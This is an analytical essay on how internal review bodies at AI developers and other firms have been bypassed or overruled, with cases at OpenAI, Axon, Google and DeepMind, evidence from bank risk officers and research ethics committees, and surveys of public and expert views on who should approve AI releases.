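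OpenAI's directors heard about the breach by accident, when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a board meeting and asked whether they knew about it, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. She also reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told the board that the DSB had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork, she found that the DSB had approved only one.

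Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave evidence about the company's safety practices in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to TechCrunch, she thought the model in India posed no great risk but the precedent mattered. She was right to separate the risk from the precedent. To skip the review, Microsoft had to assume the model was safe enough, which was what the DSB existed to decide. Staff who skip one review without trouble will also find it easier to skip the next, when the model may be more dangerous.

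A second allegation of this kind emerged at the trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made much the same claim about GPT-4 Turbo, probably referring to the same episode, while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Assuming Molo's facts were true, Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra noted that Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour.

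Bypassing a review body lets people avoid arguing with the reviewers or admitting to defying them. Management can describe it as a misunderstanding about whether the rule applied, and the reviewers may never find out.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could only advise, but in 2019 the company followed its advice not to put face recognition on body cameras.

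In 2022 the board considered a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The members voted eight to four against it. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked on the controls a responsible trial would need.

A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones, guided by a network of cameras, to stop mass shootings. The project was far larger than the one the board had voted down. Nine board members wrote in their resignation statement that they had pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement. They objected to the constant surveillance the plan would involve, and to a company offering it as an answer to a massacre that had just happened.

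Smith paused the project within days of announcing it. He said he had wanted to start a conversation about a possible solution and had not set a launch date. Axon later formed a new advisory council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list, a use the first board had opposed. Face recognition had improved since 2019, and the change may have been reasonable, but most of the people who set the original condition were no longer there to judge it.

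Smith broke no rule by rejecting advice. The members had stronger grounds to complain about the larger plan, because the company had not properly consulted them on it. Their resignations seem to have achieved more than their vote, though the heavy outside criticism Axon faced that weekend could also have caused the pause. Advisers whose reputations the company values have real power when they threaten to resign, but they can resign only once, and the company then chooses their replacements.

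### Google's council and DeepMind Health's reviewers

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and dissolved it eight days later. The council's eight members were to advise the company on developing AI. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, blamed the council's design. Google wanted it to meet only four times a year, without pay, and never made clear which projects it would monitor, to whom it would report, or which executives would act on its recommendations.

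Those faults would probably have made the council ineffective, but it ended so quickly because of a dispute over its members. More than 2,000 Google employees had signed a letter demanding the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member had already withdrawn. Google said that the council could not function as the company had wanted and that the company would start again.

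Google abolished the council before it had given any advice, so its advice cannot have been the reason. It failed because many of the people who would have worked with it did not accept the choice of members. A company that picks outside reviewers to represent society has to decide which views to include, and Google made that decision without involving its staff or publishing its reasons.

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers for its health business. The business made Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient's kidneys might be failing. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 the British data regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law by doing so. The reviewers could question staff, pay for outside expertise and publish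 their findings, but they had no power to stop any of the company's work.

DeepMind's independent panel published two annual reports. In the second, in June 2018, it pressed the company to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent, Alphabet. That November, Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. The panel would close because DeepMind had designed it for a British business and Streams was now meant for use worldwide. DeepMind had promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or products. It said in November that the hospitals would still control the data, but the panel that could have checked this was closing.

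The official reason was plausible, since a panel of British public figures might be a poor choice to oversee an app in other countries. But Google could have kept the reviewers until it had a replacement. A reorganisation lets management end scrutiny without having to say that it disagreed with the reviewers.

Companies can also weaken a review body by closing the teams that supply its evidence. Campbell left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after the company had disbanded two safety teams, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI offered members of both teams the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she testified that it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without the teams' work.

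### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive of the whole organisation, and no shareholder could outvote them. On 17 November, four of the six directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist) removed Sam Altman on the grounds that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but he returned as chief executive within five days.

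OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the dismissal. In its summary of the review, published in March 2024, the company attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Although the directors were not blocking a product, the case matters here because other controls on a chief executive ultimately depend on the power to dismiss him. If he ships a model that a committee has blocked, the directors can order him to withdraw it, and if he refuses, they have to replace him.

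Safety review also had more to do with the loss of trust than the summary suggests. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that she had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that the board did not get the information it needed to do its job (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that release (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so her testimony should be treated with some caution.

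At the trial, Toner said there had been "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) quoted her describing a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure could work only if the leadership kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

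Altman disputed this. According to KTVU, he testified that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion, but that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings. The jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that verdict and dismissed the claims, so the trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors or skipped a safety review.

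### How the decision came undone

The directors first made Murati interim chief executive. Within three days Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say "There's been an evil coup".

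Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company. Its offer of jobs still gave it influence. According to trial testimony reported in California Insider, Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threat much more credible and gave Altman more power to demand his return.

The directors agreed on 21 November to reinstate Altman. Three of the four who had voted to dismiss him resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. In return, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and a law firm was to investigate what had happened.

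Nadella also influenced the choice of new directors. He acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others, and said he had "proposed mostly general business leaders" because he did not see safety as the challenge. Courthouse News reported that the jury saw texts in which he and Altman discussed candidates. Campbell testified that she had worried at the time that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won" and predicted that OpenAI would move further from its original safety-first approach. That prediction was partly wrong, because the new board created the Safety and Security Committee six months later, and the committee has since delayed at least two models.

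### The case against the directors

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but explained little, and their public statement gave no example of what he had concealed. Murati had her own complaints about him, yet she wanted him to stay, pressed the board for a fuller justification, and feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the directors could not satisfy an executive who shared many of their concerns, they were unlikely to persuade hundreds of engineers who had heard none of them.

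The directors had also prepared badly. OpenAI's summary of the law firm's review said that they had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner has said that they kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them. That is a good reason for silence before the vote, but it does not explain why they had no detailed statement ready for the afternoon or why they had not arranged for the executives who had complained to speak in support.

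Critics also thought the directors cared too little about the people who would suffer if the company collapsed. The New York Times reported that Toner had told OpenAI's leaders the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the charter, because the board's duty was to humanity and not to the company. But hundreds of people stood to lose their jobs, and many customers depended on OpenAI's models. If the directors were prepared to accept that outcome, they owed these people an explanation of why it was worthwhile.

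The journalist Kara Swisher called the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman "a clod of a board". Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, defended them, arguing that evidence published since had supported their doubts about Altman. Both views can be correct, since a board may have good reasons for a dismissal and still handle it terribly. The law firm came close to this position when it found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Toner and McCauley disagreed with this finding and complained that OpenAI had not shared the report inside or outside the company, according to The Decoder.

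When asked on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, Toner said "of course" and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) also reports her view that we are in a bad position if our hopes depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures with more people involved. The same reasoning counts against relying on four directors who don't explain their decisions to anyone.

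### Comparing the failures

| Body | Formal power | What went wrong | What became of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2018 | Inspect and publish | Google absorbed the business they reviewed | Closed in the reorganisation |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Advise, on unclear terms | Staff rejected its membership | Closed after eight days |
| Deployment Safety Board, 2022 | Approve deployments | Microsoft tested a model first | Approved the tests afterwards, by Microsoft's account |
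| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Advise | The company announced a larger version of a project it had opposed | Nine members resigned |
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff threatened to leave, with Microsoft's help | Three of the four resigned |

In these five cases, stronger formal powers did not produce better results. The DSB could refuse approval and OpenAI's directors could dismiss anyone, but Axon's ethics board, which could only advise, is the only one whose protest may have stopped a product. Axon wanted to benefit from its members' reputations. OpenAI's directors had no similar leverage over the staff, whose skills Microsoft was ready to pay for. This suggests that a body's real authority may depend on such leverage, but five cases, all of them failures, are weak evidence for a general rule.

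Most of the cases involved surprise. The DSB approved a test that Microsoft had already run, and Axon's ethics board had almost no time to respond to a plan that was new to it. At OpenAI, the directors surprised everyone else but fared no better than the bodies that were caught by surprise.

### Losing the right and losing the ability

The DSB had as good a claim to approve deployments after the Indian test as before, and the breach counts against Microsoft alone. If Microsoft could end the DSB's right to decide by ignoring it, the right would never have bound Microsoft.

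A body that everyone ignores for years has a weaker claim to authority. Joseph Raz, who justified authority by the service it provides, thought there was a strong case that political authority is legitimate only if people generally follow it, because much of its value lies in coordinating what they do. A review body that cannot affect any release provides no such service. It may even do harm if customers and regulators relax because they think somebody is checking. Its members can also forfeit some of their claim to authority, for instance by approving a test after the fact without protest and letting the company cite that approval.

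OpenAI's directors are a different case because they still held their authority and used it to agree to a settlement. They could legally have refused, kept their seats and governed whatever remained of the company. But they could not enforce their decision without consequences they were unwilling to accept. Whether they should have accepted those consequences depends on how much danger they thought Altman posed, which they have never fully explained.

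### Resistance by employees and investors

The employees did hold the directors to account in one sense. Buchanan and Keohane's three elements of accountability are a standard, information and a penalty. The employees certainly imposed a penalty through their letter. They had poor information, largely because the directors told them so little. Their standard is the hardest element to identify, since the signatories had several reasons to want Altman back. One was money, because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

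The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how many people thought the directors had no right to act. Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman and voted to remove him, signed the letter. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Others may have reasoned the same way once it was clear most of their colleagues would leave. They could have signed even if they believed that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman and had good grounds to do so.

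Microsoft had less claim to a say. OpenAI had warned investors to treat their money as something like a donation, and McCauley described the nonprofit as "structured to resist pressure from investors". Even Milton Friedman did not expect a charitable corporation to put profit first. Nadella had good reason to protect Microsoft's shareholders and the customers who relied on OpenAI's models, which entitled him to offer Altman a job but not to veto a decision by a charity's directors.

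Google's staff had a better case in 2019, because they stood to gain nothing financially and said openly what they objected to. Employees can also resist products, not just reviewers. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. Staff pressure is therefore a check on whoever is in charge, and it can help a review body if the staff agree with it. But employees cannot represent the public, because they know more about the product than outsiders do and earn more from its release. In the OpenAI dispute, the people at risk from a badly supervised company could not make a comparable threat.

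A block on a release would probably meet less resistance than Altman's dismissal did. Waiting three months for better filters would do the staff little harm, and few engineers would leave over it. Removing a popular chief executive in the middle of a share sale was a much harder test of the directors' authority, and they gave employees almost no reason to accept the decision.

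## Statistical studies of internal checks in banking and medical research

Finding out whether review bodies usually make a company's products safer requires comparing many reviewed and unreviewed releases, not just a handful of cases. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI developers. If 10% of unreviewed releases caused serious harm and review cut this to 5%, a researcher would need more than 400 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a few companies have a review body with real power, and they have released far fewer major models than that. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is known to have made two formal requests for delay, but its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which releases it examined closely.

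Banks and hospitals have had internal checks for decades, and there are enough of these checks to study statistically. Researchers have mainly asked whether banks with stronger risk managers lose less money and whether different ethics committees treat the same study alike.

### Strong risk managers and large losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. It combined six facts about each bank in each year:

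- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent for the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether she was among the five best-paid executives
- how her pay compared with the chief executive's (estimated where the bank did not disclose it)
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

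The researchers used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to set the weights according to how the six facts varied together, so they did not have to decide which mattered most. The index measures standing, expertise and attention rather than any power to block decisions, so it is closer to a measure of real authority than of formal authority.

The outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. It averaged 4.7% over the whole period. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, or a loss of about 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower, or a loss of about 4.1%.

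Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. These banks at first seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

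### Who the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined the chain of command at banks in the same crisis. They started with 372 American banks and could establish the reporting lines at 85, mostly large ones. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement on record.

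The shares of these 85 banks lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more than the rest, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 points less. The direction makes sense, because a chief executive who wants growth can ignore a subordinate's warning more easily than a board can ignore its own officer's. But the 52-point gap between the two groups is too large to attribute to the reporting line, and it rests on 13 banks in an analysis with 16 explanatory variables. The result held when the researchers used profits instead of share returns, and when they allowed for how banks had fared in the 1998 crisis, but these tests mostly reused the same few banks.

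Having a risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference. Having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, offset by about 5 points for each meeting per year. By these estimates, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

Banks with more independent directors also did no better in the crisis, and in some of the analyses did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggested that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, a review body whose members are independent of management but want what investors want may be a weak check.

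### The problem with checks that companies choose

Both results could appear even if risk officers achieved nothing. A cautious bank may lend carefully and also hire a powerful risk officer, so its caution explains both the hire and the small losses. The bias can also run the other way, because a bank that plans to trade heavily in risky assets has more need of a strong risk officer. A simple comparison would then make the officer look useless or even harmful.

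Ellul and Yerramilli looked for each pattern in how banks responded to Russia's 1998 financial crisis. If banks matched their controls to their risks, those that suffered most in the crisis should have strengthened their risk management most. They did not, and their risk management remained weaker than other banks' over the following decade. Companies that most need a check may therefore be the least likely to adopt one voluntarily.

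Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not of a change in its appetite for risk. After a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from the changes that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that a bank might copy its peers' risk management, but that its peers' choices should not otherwise affect its losses years later. The link between strong risk management and lower tail risk remained. The method is not decisive, because banks of similar size also share supervisors and markets, which might affect their losses in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that restraint by risk managers and changes in a bank's appetite for risk were both important, and very difficult to separate.

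Aebi and colleagues wrote that they had no valid way to make such a correction. They recorded reporting lines in 2006, before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. An unmeasured difference between the banks could still have caused both.

The same problem would arise in studies of AI developers. If the company with the most powerful review body had the fewest accidents, its founders' caution might explain both.

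### When the law imposed the check

A law that forces companies to adopt a check avoids much of this problem, because the companies did not choose it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to change with banks that already met the requirements, using the volatility of daily share returns as their main measure of risk.

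Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but no further at the 14 banks that had to create a committee than at the 38 that already had one. A second test, comparing banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, also found no effect. Risk seemed to rise by about 23% of the typical level at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer. But there were only four such banks, and the increase was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

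Those two years also weaken the main comparison, which assumes that risk in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. During the crisis, risk rose more at the banks that already had a committee or a risk officer. Risk at these banks then had further to fall, which could hide a real benefit of the law at the others.

The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and tried 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the compulsory check was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. The versions reuse the same banks, so they provide much less evidence than 120 separate studies would. Still, a large reduction in risk would probably have shown up more often.

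Balasubramanyan and colleagues offered two explanations. Banks may have appointed people without giving them any power, or closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, with no clear change on average. They also cited Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring chief risk officers. Pernell and colleagues attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be reckless. An AI developer could similarly train a more dangerous model because it has a committee to catch the problems.

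These findings are more compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's than they seem. Under the broad definition in the earlier study, every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so the index mostly distinguished strong officers from weak ones. The Dodd-Frank research compared having a committee or an officer with having none. An officer with high standing may restrain a bank while one appointed to satisfy a regulator does not. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also said they could not tell whether a bank that freely chooses a committee becomes safer.

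*Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, found significantly better performance at those whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which broadly means deciding in advance how much risk to accept. That fits the argument for giving a review body a specific standard, although the banks that adopted these practices may also have been better run in other ways.

### The same study before 43 committees

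Researchers have mostly measured how ethics committees work, because the committees' benefits are hard to observe. When a committee stops a dangerous study, nobody finds out how many people the study would have hurt. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, collected 43 studies of American committees and found plenty of evidence about membership, procedure and disagreement, but very little about whether the committees protect participants.

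Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described how ethics committees disagreed about a single observational study in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. The researchers wanted to run the study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, and each site's committee had to review it. They had designed it to qualify for a quick review under the federal rules. Ten sites gave it one, 31 required review by the full committee, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have handled it the same way only 56% of the time.

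Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form, and only 12% asked for changes to procedure or substance. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals.

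Only one site refused the study outright, so the sites agreed much more on whether it could go ahead than on how. Most of the burden came from conditions and delay, which are also the powers that AI developers' review bodies seem to use most. This was a single low-risk project, and a dangerous drug trial might have produced more agreement, or more refusals.

American rules have since removed much of this variation. The National Institutes of Health has generally required a single committee for the multi-site studies it funds since 2018, and a wider federal rule followed in 2020. A single review should avoid a great deal of duplicated work, but it also makes disagreement harder to see, because nobody learns what the other 42 committees would have said. It is still unclear whether the committees are effective. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes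 for Congress, recommended that regulators examine ways to measure how well the committees protect participants.

### Why consistency matters to the person blocked

Suppose the chief executive in the imagined March release learns that a second committee, equally qualified and with the same test results, would have let her ship. The company can no longer tell her that the block followed from the evidence, because it depended partly on who was on the committee. This also weakens Joseph Raz's argument for authority, which requires the committee to be a better judge than she is. Either one of the committees is wrong or the question has no single right answer, and it isn't obvious in either case why the first committee's view should replace hers.

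She might still have reason to comply, because someone has to decide and two chief executives might disagree just as often. Inconsistency counts against a review body only to the extent that management would be more consistent, or that the body claims an expertise its verdicts don't show. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, since ethics committees that all fear the same regulator could agree with one another and all be too cautious.

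### From banks and hospitals to AI releases

Researchers should not assume that the effects measured in banking would be the same size in AI. They can record a bank's share price every trading day, and large losses happen often enough to count. There is no comparable record of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Share prices also measure losses to shareholders, whereas the best argument for an AI review body is that it protects people other than shareholders, whom even a profitable release could endanger.

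The finding that a committee's mere existence guarantees little is more likely to apply to AI developers. It does not depend on an exact measurement, and it is plausible because a company can appoint people to a committee and then tell them nothing. But banks already have capital rules and government supervisors, so a compulsory committee may have added little scrutiny. AI developers have much less outside supervision, so a committee could achieve more at a developer than at a bank, though a developer could also more easily get away with a powerless one.

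The evidence on reporting lines is only suggestive. It gives some reason to worry about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by leadership, and to prefer a group that can report its findings directly to the board. Thirteen banks in one crisis are too few to settle the matter, and Ellul and Yerramilli's study is not a fully independent test because it covers the same crisis and many of the same banks.

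Inconsistency is probably a bigger problem for AI developers than for hospitals. Ethics committees review many similar studies under shared federal rules, yet they still disagreed about a routine one. In one year, a developer's review body might examine a coding model, a model with published weights, and a training run, with few precedents for any of them. Outsiders cannot compare its verdicts with another committee's, because each company reviews only its own models.

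A developer could measure how consistent its reviews are without waiting for an accident. It could give the files on past releases to a second panel that does not know the first panel's verdicts, and count how often the two agree. Even 20 files would reveal disagreement on the scale that Green and colleagues encountered.

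## Surveys and experiments on who people accept as the decider

A committee could reach consistent verdicts and still fail because managers ignore it or staff rebel. Surveys and experiments can measure a committee's perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept its decisions, but not whether people should accept them.

Researchers have mostly questioned experts and the public, and less often the managers who would have to hold back a product, although these managers' acceptance matters most in the week of a launch.

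### Expert opinion in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. They invited 92 people, chosen for their expertise and availability rather than at random, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Twenty-five respondents, nearly half, worked at AI developers, the companies that would have to adopt the practices.

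| Practice | Answers | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| At least two people make critical decisions | 38 | 84.2% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

None of the 50 statements was about a binding veto. The board risk committee would be a permanent committee of directors that "oversees the lab's risk management practices", so experts could agree with the statement whether they wanted the committee to stop releases or only to read reports. The statement about two people comes closer to a second approval, but both of them could be managers. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from the list, two respondents suggested internal review boards. A third proposed something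 close to a veto, with controls to prevent any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's governance mechanisms had found potentially harmful.

The high percentages are only modest evidence of support, because agreement was high across the survey, averaging 85.2% per statement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' abstract wording had made them easier to agree with. Support for the board committee and the risk officer was below the survey average, mainly because about a tenth of respondents answered "don't know". Among those who gave an opinion, about 91% supported the committee and 88% the officer.

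Respondents from AI developers rated the audit team, which would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, lower than academics did (an average of 1.12 against 1.73, on a scale from −2 to 2). They rated a board risk committee higher than academics did (1.61 against 1.00). Neither difference was statistically significant, and few respondents were academics. Still, people inside a company might plausibly prefer oversight by its directors to an audit team that their managers don't control.

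The experts gave these opinions a year before OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, so they were judging proposals that had almost no track record at AI developers. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts suggested that governments might lack the expertise to audit models before deployment and that independent specialists could do it better. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a larger survey of 272 experts in late 2025, published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey included a question about which actors, such as developers and deployers, were responsible for addressing AI risks, but an expert could answer that developers were responsible without having any view on who inside the company should decide.

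### An experiment with Facebook posts

Content moderation allows a more direct test, because researchers can show people similar decisions and vary who supposedly made them. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) recruited American Facebook users through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 93. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a real post or leave it up. The posts concerned violence, hate speech or misinformation, and the researchers chose them mainly because people in an earlier test had disagreed about them.

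The researchers picked each outcome at random. They attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of Facebook users. Participants then answered five questions, including whether they trusted the decider and whether it should have the authority to make such decisions. The researchers combined the answers into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range.

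The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to beat the panel because it was more democratic, but many participants worried that jurors would impose their own views or that nobody would vet them properly. A review body might therefore win public acceptance without being elected, though that does not answer Friedman's objection to unelected power.

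The most relevant comparison for a review body is between the panel and the contractors, who apply the company's rules on its behalf. The panel scored 1.0 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether people think experts are an improvement on the company's own decision makers. Contractors are also a poor stand-in for a chief executive, who has far more authority and a much larger stake in the result.

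Agreement with the outcome mattered far more than who decided. The score was about 7.4 points higher among participants who most agreed with a decision than among those who most disagreed with it. This effect was about the same for every decider, so disagreement lowered the experts' score about as much as anyone else's. On average, a contractor who made the decision a participant wanted would have scored well above an expert panel that made the opposite one.

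If people react to releases in the same way, hospital staff waiting for the imagined model in March will judge the committee mostly by the delay, and people afraid of an epidemic mostly by the protection. Better-qualified members would improve the committee's standing with both groups, but probably not by enough to make them agree about it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a committee that people have known for years, because participants had only a short description of each decider and nothing at stake. They also gave little weight to independence. Only 8% of those who chose the panel as the most impartial decider mentioned it. Participants might have cared more about independence if they had known who appointed the experts and who could dismiss them.

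A much larger experiment on AI rules found a similar pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which differed in their aim (safety or innovation), who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules were national or international. Aiming for safety rather than innovation made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while having governments rather than firms write the rules made it only about 3 points more likely.

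This small preference for governments appeared in China, Germany, the UK and the US, but Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and there was no clear preference in India or South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should write the rules, not who should apply them to a particular product. Also, "technology firms" could mean either the executives or a committee set up to restrain them.

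### Polls on who should control releases

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was that a responsible entity oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% rated it at least six out of ten. Respondents then answered the key question, which was about increasingly capable systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?"

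The possible answers included private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among people who chose some kind of organisation, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues counted companies' internal review boards as part of private industry, so people who trusted a company's safety committee but not its chief executive could only give the same answer, "private firms", as people who trusted only the chief executive.

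Other polls treat the company as a single decider too. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* surveyed more than 1,600 people, who trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety. They might have distrusted Anthropic's managers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or both, but most had probably never heard of the trust.

Americans seem to accept that somebody should be able to stop a release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (June 2026) reported that 89% of 1,690 adults supported review of the most powerful systems by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 80% supported letting federal authorities "block the release" of any system "found to pose a risk". The second proposal is hard to oppose because its wording treats the risk as already found and mentions no harm from delay. A poll that mentioned hospital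 patients waiting for the model might find less support.

In polling by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, voters preferred required review before release to voluntary review by nearly three to one (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). A company's own review body is normally voluntary, so this counts against relying on one alone. But people who want required review might still welcome an internal committee as an extra check, or until a law exists. The institute's 1,007 respondents also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21% (*The AI Safety Majority*). That is at least consistent with a committee that sets conditions for a release instead of refusing it outright.

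Trust in the government is an unstable alternative to trust in companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The party in power probably explains part of the change. An internal body might benefit if people see it as less partisan, but Google's external council lost the support of many employees in 2019 over one member's politics.

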